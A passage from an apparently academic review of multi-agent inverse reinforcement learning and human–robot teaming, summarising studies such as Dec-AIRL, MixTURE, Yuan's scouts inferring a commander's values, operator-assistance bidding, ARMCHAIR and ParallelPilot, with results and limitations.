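| Expert | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

For the second test, four pairs of people removed blemished onions from a conveyor, producing 40 recordings. The policies Dec-AIRL learned from these recordings led to 27 conflicts over 2,304 states, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL. One MA-AIRL conflict happened because the robot inferred that the person was holding a blemished onion and expected her to throw it away. She had seen the other side, found the onion sound and put it back on the conveyor just as the robot put its own onion there. The training data included the person's judgement of each onion, but during the task only she knew it, so the robot had to guess.

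A real robot arm then sorted ten onions with a lab member in each of five sessions. On average, the pair removed three of four blemished onions with Dec-AIRL and three of five with MA-AIRL, while two people removed all four. The one-onion difference between the two methods is weak evidence over so few sessions, and the lab members followed a fixed routine.

Suresh, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to teams whose members come and go. Their model adds a label c for the current team. With three agents there are seven possible teams, one for each non-empty group. A function Γ(c, a, c′) gives the probability that the next team is c′ after team c takes joint action a, so an agent can call in a colleague. The reward also depends on c, and the discriminator compares teams as well as states and actions.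 The learned reward therefore has to balance faster work against the use of another member's time.

In a simulated firefighting task with up to three agents, an open team took 12.4 steps and a closed team, which was complete from the start, took 10.3. But the open team called its second and third members only when it needed them, so its members worked 29.9 steps in total, compared with 31.0 for the closed team. The open team's average reward was also higher, at 37.9 compared with 35.7.

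The other task was assembling a table. A robot can position the parts, but a person has to drive the screws. In simulation, the open version reduced the person's time from 16.3 steps to 13.2 and increased the robot's from 16.3 to 19.6. Suresh and colleagues generated the training recordings from their own knowledge of the task and of human preferences. They therefore built the value of the person's time into the data, and the method did not learn it from any particular person.

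Six people then assembled the table with a real robot arm, in two different orders, and every trial succeeded. By waiting for the robot's call, participants saved about 18% of the time they would have spent if present throughout. The researchers encouraged them to behave like the human in the learned policy, and the robot followed a table of actions exported from the trained network. The pilot tested whether the robot called at a suitable moment, but not whether it could adapt to someone who worked differently. *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suresh, 2024) partly addresses this with a version that learns a different reward for each type of human partner and allows a partner's type to change.

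### One person demonstrating for several robots

A single person demonstrating for a whole team must decide what every robot does and, if the robots communicate, what messages each one sends. Seraj, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed-Initiative Multiagent Apprenticeship Learning for Human Training of Robot Teams*, present a method that doesn't require her to choose the messages. Their test case is a team that fights wildfires. Some robots can see fires but not put them out, and the others can put them out but see nothing, so the team fails without messages.

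In the MixTURE method, the person demonstrates only the robots' movements and firefighting. Each robot has its own discriminator, which compares its behaviour with the person's, and the robots train on a combination of the resulting rewards. They also learn what messages to send during this training. Each message is a list of numbers that passes from one robot's network into another's, so training can use an error in the receiver's action to correct what the sender transmits. Another network learns to reconstruct each outgoing message from the team's actions and the messages the sender received, which pushes the robots toward sending similar messages in similar situations.

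Fifty-five people demonstrated the task with and without messages, at three levels of difficulty. When they left out the messages, their reported workload fell by 44%, their usability rating of the system rose by 46%, and they scored better in the game. In a separate test with artificial demonstrations, ten robots trained with MixTURE put out all the fires in 56 steps on average. Robots trained with an earlier method that relied on demonstrated messages took 80 steps, which was apparently the time limit.

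This arrangement has one human and several robots, as in the multi-robot CIRL game, but the robots learn how to act rather than what the human wants. If she later cared more about saving a village than about putting out every fire, they would have no θ to update and would need new demonstrations. *CoRE* (2026) has the same limitation. It trains one policy from team demonstrations and installs a copy in every robot. Acting on their own observations, the copies succeeded in 84.2% of trials on a set of manipulation tasks, compared with 90.4% for a central controller that observed everything.

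The table compares what the methods learn and how. None of them recovers the reward of one particular person, and none revises its estimate of the reward once the robots are at work. (ARMCHAIR, a system for one person with several robots, also uses IRL.)

| Method | What it learns | Training | At work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | A reward per agent | Central | A controller directs all agents |
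| MIRL-ToM | A reward per agent | Separate for each agent, using recordings of the whole team | Tested only in simulation |
| MAMQL | A reward per agent | Joint simulation, with a critic per agent | Each agent follows a fixed policy |
| Dec-AIRL and its open-team version | One team reward | Central critic | The robot follows a fixed policy |
| MixTURE | Policies and messages | Central | Robots follow fixed policies and exchange messages |

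### Why different rewards fit the same recordings

One problem in ordinary IRL is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Teams add a second problem, because the right action for one member depends on what the others do, and the same rewards can support several equilibria.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with two hunters who each choose between a stag and a hare. If both hunt the stag, each receives A, and if both hunt hares, each receives D. If they split up, the one hunting the stag receives C and the one hunting a hare receives B. An observer who only ever sees both hunt the stag can conclude that neither would gain by switching alone, so A is at least B. She learns nothing about C or D, so she cannot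 predict what either hunter would do if the other hunted a hare. If she also allows the hunters to have different payoffs, she has only two inequalities for eight unknown numbers.

Occasional mistakes make the data more informative, because people make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little. In an example from the paper, A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0. The hunters are noisily rational to different, known degrees and choose the stag 78% and 89% of the time. The observer can work out from these two frequencies that A − B is about 3 and D − C is about 1, but cannot determine the four individual values.

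The remaining uncertainty can reverse what an assistant should do. If C = 5 and D = 6 while A and B stay the same, both differences are unchanged, so the hunters behave exactly as before. But each now receives 6 when both hunt hares and only 3 when both hunt the stag. A helpful assistant would steer them toward the stag under the original payoffs and toward the hares under the new ones.

If we knew that the hunters share one reward, as the players in a CIRL game do, we could settle the matter. They would receive the same amount when they split up, so B = C. Then A = B + 3 and D = B + 1, so hunting the stag together is best. We would also need to know how noisy each hunter is. If both were equally noisy and chose the stag equally often, their frequencies would give one equation instead of two, and the reward would remain uncertain even if we knew it was shared.

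Freihaut and Ramponi also prove a bound on how much data a learner needs to estimate the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. The bound grows with the number of joint actions, and so exponentially with the number of players. More recent work has not removed the ambiguity. *DIML* (2026) calls it a central theme of the field, and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) returns a set of feasible rewards when the data do not identify a single one.

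Conventions can also confuse the learner. Suppose two cooks must add two different items to a meal, and in every recording cook 1 adds the bread and cook 2 the meat. The cooks may have chosen these roles once, at random, and kept them, or the person they serve may want cook 1 to add the bread. The recordings have probability 1/2 under the first explanation and 1 under the second, so a learner that starts with even odds gives the second a probability of 2/3, however many meals it has seen. A learner that assumes the cooks choose roles afresh at every meal makes the same mistake as a robot that counts copied evidence repeatedly, and after ten meals it gives the second explanation a probability of 99.9%.

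### What a teacher would add

A person who wanted to teach could resolve this by having the cooks swap roles once and accepting whatever meal resulted. The cooks in the recordings had no reason to swap, since their usual roles worked. Similarly, one hunter could show what he does when the other goes after a hare, which recordings of a successful pair might never include. In a CIRL game, such a demonstration can be worthwhile even if it earns less immediate reward, because the robots will use what they learn from it.

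Active teaching also lets a human teacher respond to what the robots have already learned. In *R2BC*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) tested a procedure in which the teacher controls one robot at a time while the others follow their current policies. After each turn the teacher moves to the next robot, and at regular intervals every robot retrains on the demonstrations it has received. The teacher therefore sees the team's mistakes and can show each robot how to cope with them.

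In four simulated tasks with two or three robots, this method worked as well as or better than learning from near-perfect recordings of the whole team acting together. Those recordings rarely showed how to recover from an error. The method's results became unreliable when the other robots stood still or moved at random during the demonstrations instead of using what they had learned.

Mattson and colleagues also gave 240 demonstrations by each method for each of two tasks with three real robots. To control all three at once, the demonstrator needed two game controllers and could often attend to only one or two robots. When the robots had to push a block together, those taught one at a time scored 5.9 times as high as those taught all at once. They scored 3.25 times as high in a navigation task, but with only five starting positions that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).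 The researchers gave all the demonstrations themselves and have not yet tested the procedure with people who do not know how it works. The robots learned only which actions to copy, so the experiment supports teaching a team interactively but does not show that the team would infer the teacher's reward.

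## Experiments: one person with several robots

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, studied a team of robots that, unlike those in the R2BC experiment, infers a person's values while working for her. The researchers used a computer game that has most of the parts of a multi-robot CIRL game.

### Three scouts and a commander

The participant plays a commander whose three robot scouts must find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 × 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles and collect resources. These four goals have weights that add up to 100%. Only the commander sees the weights, so they are the game's θ.

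In each round, every scout proposes a route, and she accepts or rejects it. A scout follows an accepted route as far as it can. If she rejects the route, the scout makes a new plan from the team's updated estimate of θ and carries it out without asking again, so she cannot steer a scout by rejecting routes until it offers the one she wants.

The scouts first read her answers literally. For one proposal, let f list the expected results, goal by goal, of plans that include it, and let f′ list the results of plans that leave it out. The scouts assume that

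P(accept) = exp(β θ·f) / (exp(β θ·f) + exp(β θ·f′)),

where θ·f is the weighted sum of the results and β sets how reliably she prefers the better option. They then shift their estimate of θ in the direction that makes her answers more probable. As an illustration, suppose a detour would gain one unit of exploration and lose one unit of time. The scouts start with 25% on every goal, so they expect her to accept or reject it with equal probability. If she accepts, they might raise exploration to 35% and lower time to 15%. If she rejects, they make the opposite change.

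In a second, pragmatic step, the scouts assume that she is teaching. Three proposals allow 2³ = 8 combinations of answers. For each combination, the scouts calculate how a literal team would revise its estimate, and they assume that she tends to choose the combination that brings this estimate closest to the true weights. They then adjust their own estimate again, based on how her actual answers differ from those they expected. The scouts don't know the true weights, so they use the result of the literal step in their place.

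Yuan and colleagues describe the three scouts as sharing a single mental state, which covers the map, the weights and the kinds of explanation the commander prefers. One planner also chooses the routes for all three. The team is therefore the combined robot of the shared view, and all three scouts learn from the commander's answer to any one of them. If each scout learned only from the answer to its own proposal, it would receive about 16 answers in a typical game instead of 48, and the three estimates could come to differ. The experiment did not include this version.

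### What explanations changed

The scouts always propose the plan they currently think best, even when another question would tell them more about θ. Their proposals therefore show the commander their current estimate of θ. If she cares about suspicious devices and all three proposed routes avoid them, she can see that the scouts have misunderstood her. Yuan and colleagues also worried that the scouts would look unreliable if they chose proposals because they were uncertain about them.

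To test how much more the scouts should tell her, the researchers randomly assigned students to three groups and analysed data from 45 in each. The scouts used the same method of inference and planning in every group. The agreement in the table is Kendall's rank correlation between the scouts' estimated weights and the true ones. It is 1 if the two orders of goals match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

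| Group | What came with each proposal | Agreement with the true weights | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | A description of the route | 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | Its main benefit | 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | Also its costs and the scouts' changing weights | 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

If no goals tie, a correlation of 0.5 means the scouts ordered 75% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.2 means 60%. Both groups with explanations were ahead of the proposal-only group a quarter of the way through the game and stayed ahead. They did not differ significantly from each other.

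The participants also estimated the scouts' weights as the game went on. Without explanations, their estimates were no better at the end than at the start. Full explanations improved the estimates most, but this did not significantly improve what the scouts learned. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had no attention left for the extra detail, or because they needed only a rough understanding to pick the best of eight possible answers.

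The figures may overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers removed 13 participants whose alignment results were outliers. They also did not compare the pragmatic update with a literal one, so the experiment supports explaining proposals but does not show that the pragmatic step helped. They left the effect of alignment on task performance to future work. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached the destination eventually.

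Studies with a single robot suggest that accuracy, trust and performance should be measured separately. Bhat (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a robot that used IRL to learn a person's values during the task. Learning these values increased trust and perceived performance when the robot started with a poor prior. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), an artificial agent watched a player walk toward a work station and tried to fetch the right tool. Across 279 participants, showing players which goal the agent had inferred made the collaboration feel better but did not improve performance.

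### Too many robots to watch

Yuan's commander judges three proposals per round. A commander with twelve scouts would have to judge twelve, or let some scouts act without her. A person's workload also grows with the number of robots when robots sometimes get stuck and need the person to take over. Suppose each robot needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. With four robots, at least two need help at once about 5% of the time. With twelve, this happens 34% of the time, and the operator also has to notice which robots need help.

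Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, a project partly funded by SCHooL, automated the choice of which robot to help. Their robots work in separate environments, and one person can control one robot at a time. The method learns from her choices while the fleet is small enough for her to watch, then makes similar choices for her in a larger fleet. It assumes that she gives each robot a score φ, which depends on the robot's state s, and picks robot i with probability

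exp(φ(sᵢ)) / Σ exp(φ(sⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all the robots. If two robots are in trouble with scores of 3 and 2, she picks the first 73% of the time. The method learns from this that the first robot needed her more. A simpler classifier, which labels every robot as either helped or not helped, would wrongly learn that the second robot was fine.

Swamy and colleagues compared the method with the classifier in a navigation task based on the video game *Doom*, with a simulated operator. Both learned from fleets of four robots and then chose which of twelve robots to help. The method's choices matched the simulated operator's true ranking 79% of the time, and the classifier's 32%.

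Twelve people then took part in a study with three main stages:

1. Each participant controlled a single robot and corrected its mistakes. The robots learned to imitate these actions.
2. The participant managed four robots and chose freely which one to control.
3. The participant managed twelve robots, sometimes choosing freely and sometimes letting the learned model switch control to a new robot at regular intervals.

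The teams earned significantly more reward when the model chose. On a seven-point scale, participants' agreement that guiding the robots was easy rose from 2.92 to 4.50. Their rating of their own success rose from 2.25 to 3.92, but after they had seen their scores the ratings were 2.92 and 3.25, and the difference was no longer significant. In a pilot, the researchers had only highlighted the suggested robot and left the choice to the user. People found this confusing and preferred automatic switching. A demonstration with three small wheeled robots also favoured the model, but one of the researchers was the only operator.

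The model learns where a person wants to intervene, which is only indirectly related to θ. One participant's model gave high scores to robots near the end of the course because the robots that participant had trained could not finish it. A better robot would have changed those scores even if the participant's goal had stayed the same. If a person is bad at choosing which robot to help, the model can at best match her choices.

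The method also scores each robot independently. This keeps the calculation simple for a large fleet, but it would fail in the kitchen game, where helping one robot add its item is worthless if another robot is about to spoil the meal.

### Bidding for an operator's help

An operator may be good at some tasks and poor at others, and the robots may not know which. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024) treat the operator's skill as a hidden quantity that the robots learn about by watching her work. For example, her chance of completing a task might be 0.4 + 0.3x, where x is an unknown skill between 0 and 1.

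In principle, a planner could solve one joint problem that covers every robot and the belief about x. But the number of joint states grows exponentially. Eight robots on a grid of 25 cells have 25⁸, or about 153 billion, combinations of positions. Costen and colleagues avoid this by having the robots bid at each step:

1. Every robot plans its own task as if the operator were always available to it.
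2. It bids the difference between the value of its best action with her help and the value of its best action alone.
3. A central controller sends her to the robot with the highest positive bid, and the others act alone.
4. The robot she helps observes the outcome, and all the robots update a shared belief about her skill.

The eight robots then solve eight problems with 25 positions each. This works because the robots compete only for the operator. Each robot has its own task, its movements don't affect the others, and the team's reward is the sum of the robots' rewards.

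A simple bid leaves out what the other robots could learn. In an example added here for illustration, robot 1 has a task worth 1, which it completes alone 60% of the time, and robot 2 has a later task worth 10, which it completes alone 50% of the time. The operator's chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9x on the first task and 0.05 + 0.8x on the second, using formulas from the paper's experiments. If every x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, these chances average 55% and 45%, so neither robot bids for her. If she tries the first task anyway, the team loses 0.05 on that task on average. But if she succeeds, her estimated chance on the second task rises to about 56%, and robot 2 should now ask for her help. After subtracting that loss, the team gains 0.28 on average, even though each robot was right not to bid when considering only its own task.

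Costen and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the bid for actions that are likely to reduce uncertainty about the operator. A robot's planning reward becomes

(1 − α) · (ordinary reward) + α · (expected fall in the variance of the belief).

The first experiment used two robots with ten tasks each. With α between 0.4 and 0.6, bidding earned about as much as a solver for the joint problem. The robots learned too little about the operator when α was low, and made too little use of what they had learned when it was high. Bidding took two minutes per decision, while the joint solver took 10.5 minutes, or about 193 minutes with a third robot.

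In a second test, four robots crossed a simulated city. Their average reward was −132 with bidding and −200 with the method of *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021), which assumes that the operator's success rates are known in advance. Bidding also did better with every team size tested from two to eight, though the average reward per robot fell as more robots shared the operator. Bidding took two minutes per decision, however, while the older method computed its whole policy in about 15 seconds. The bonus also needed a very different setting here (α = 0.99), so a designer would have to tune it for each task.

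All the operators were simulated, and their skills stayed fixed during each run. The model could represent attention as well as skill, but the tests did not include an operator who becomes tired or distracted. The researchers leave that case to future work. The robots know their own rewards from the start and learn only how well the operator can help them, not what she wants.

### Robots that decide when to help

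An operator would need to direct her robots less if they could predict her actions. In an earlier search system, people sent their intended goals to the robots by smartphone and had to divide their attention between the messages and the search. In *ARMCHAIR*, Caregnato-Neto, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) designed robots that watch a person and support her without instructions.

In the simulations, one person and two robots share a 7 × 7 metre area containing obstacles and four targets. The mission ends when the person reaches an exit. The targets are of two types, and she prefers type B. The robots should visit the targets she will skip.

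Before the mission, the system learns a model of the person from 8,000 recorded trajectories. It uses adversarial IRL, which has a discriminator much like Dec-AIRL's, to learn a policy that predicts her most likely path to the exit. During the mission, the robots use model predictive control. Every second, a central planner takes everyone's current position, predicts the person's path and computes the best plan for the robots until she reaches the exit. The robots carry out only the first step before the planner starts again. Each plan covers both the robots' movements and yes-or-no decisions, such as whether robot 2 should visit target 4.

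The plan must also keep the robots connected to each other and at least one of them connected to the person. Two team members can communicate if they are within about four metres of each other. Because the person's next step is uncertain, the planner uses a shorter range for links with her and a wider safety zone around her. One robot often stays between the person and the other robot to relay signals, which leaves only one robot free to visit targets.

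Caregnato-Neto and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations on each of two maps. They compared ARMCHAIR with a person working alone and with a version of ARMCHAIR that planned only once, at the start. The table gives averages per mission.

| Map | Method | Targets visited | Targets visited twice | Collisions | Lost connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered targets | ARMCHAIR | 4.0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
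| Scattered targets | Single plan | 4.0 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Scattered targets | Person alone | 2.7 | – | – | – |
| Grouped targets | ARMCHAIR | 3.44 | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Grouped targets | Single plan | 2.38 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| Grouped targets | Person alone | 2.39 | – | – | – |

On the second map, the first prediction was that the person would visit all four targets, so the robots with a single plan only maintained the connection. When she left early, they were no more useful than having no robots. ARMCHAIR detected her turn toward the exit and sent a robot to the remaining targets. This brought its robots closer to her, so they collided slightly more often.

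Both versions used the same learned model, so the comparison shows the benefit of replanning but not whether IRL was necessary. The learned model was also imperfect. In separate tests, it averaged 0.81 visits to type B targets per mission, compared with 1.09 for the simulated person. A simpler way to predict her path might have worked just as well if the robots had still replanned every second.

ARMCHAIR's robots use the person's preferences to predict where she will go, but they do not adopt those preferences. A type B target is worth twice as much to her as a type A target, while the robots' planner values both equally. If the robots had time for only one more target, they would take the one that was easier to reach. They also learn nothing more about her preferences during the mission. The simulated person ignored the robots except when they had already visited a target, so she did not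 try to teach them.

### Developers with several coding agents

Software developers now face a similar shortage of attention. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several AI coding agents at once, most commonly three. The developers failed to notice when agents had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what. According to measurements that Long and colleagues cite, coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second and an average adult reads about five, so a developer cannot read everything that even one agent writes.

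The ParallelPilot tool helps the developer divide up the work, records what each agent does, and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers spent up to 20 minutes on each of two projects, one with the tool and one without. Each project had six tasks, some of which depended on each other or changed the same file.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
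| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |

However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The study also did not require them to review the code or merge the agents' changes, so the speed comparison leaves out much of the work of checking. The task descriptions stated the requirements explicitly, so the agents had little to infer about what the developer wanted. Each project included one product or policy decision, but the study did not measure how well the agents anticipated it.

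In recent work with physical robots, people also tend to state their goals. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), the operator writes a prompt, and language models plan how several robots should take apart a car battery. The paper notes that some researchers see mental workload as the main bottleneck when a person has to convey intent to dozens of agents. In the *HI-GVF* experiments, the operator draws a path, which the robots leave when they find a target. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets, describes deciding when and how to intervene as a central bottleneck, since no general measure reliably predicts whether a robot's plan will still work once it is under way. None of these projects tests whether several robots can infer one person's goal from her behaviour, as Yuan's scouts do.

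### Small samples and short tasks

User studies of robot teams are often about as small as the AssistanceZero study. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) had 16 participants, 13 of whom had used robots before. They worked in pairs under three conditions.

With 16 people who each try two conditions, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, which is a large effect. It will often miss smaller ones. ParallelPilot may therefore have moderately improved the developers' sense of control without the study detecting it. Similarly, a comparison of trust in the scouts between two groups of 45 could easily miss a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations.

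Small studies are even less informative about rare failures. If none of 12 participants sees a robot do something dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 22% of participants, at 95% confidence. With 135 participants the limit is about 2%, which is far too high for an action that cannot be undone. Yuan's game could not have revealed such failures with any number of participants, because its scouts were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake.

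Short tasks also leave people little time to adapt. The scouts' commanders had about 16 rounds to learn how the scouts responded to feedback, and the developers had 20 minutes with each setup. Over several weeks, people might develop conventions with their robots, stop reading explanations or approve proposals out of habit. Swamy and colleagues note that people may also change how they choose and control robots as the fleet grows, in which case a model trained on four robots would need retraining.

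Yuan's participants also knew the exact percentage weight of each of the four goals, because the screen showed it to them. This lets researchers measure how accurately the scouts infer θ, and it matches CIRL's assumption that the human knows θ. People at home or at work rarely know their priorities so precisely, and may discover them only when a robot proposes something they dislike.
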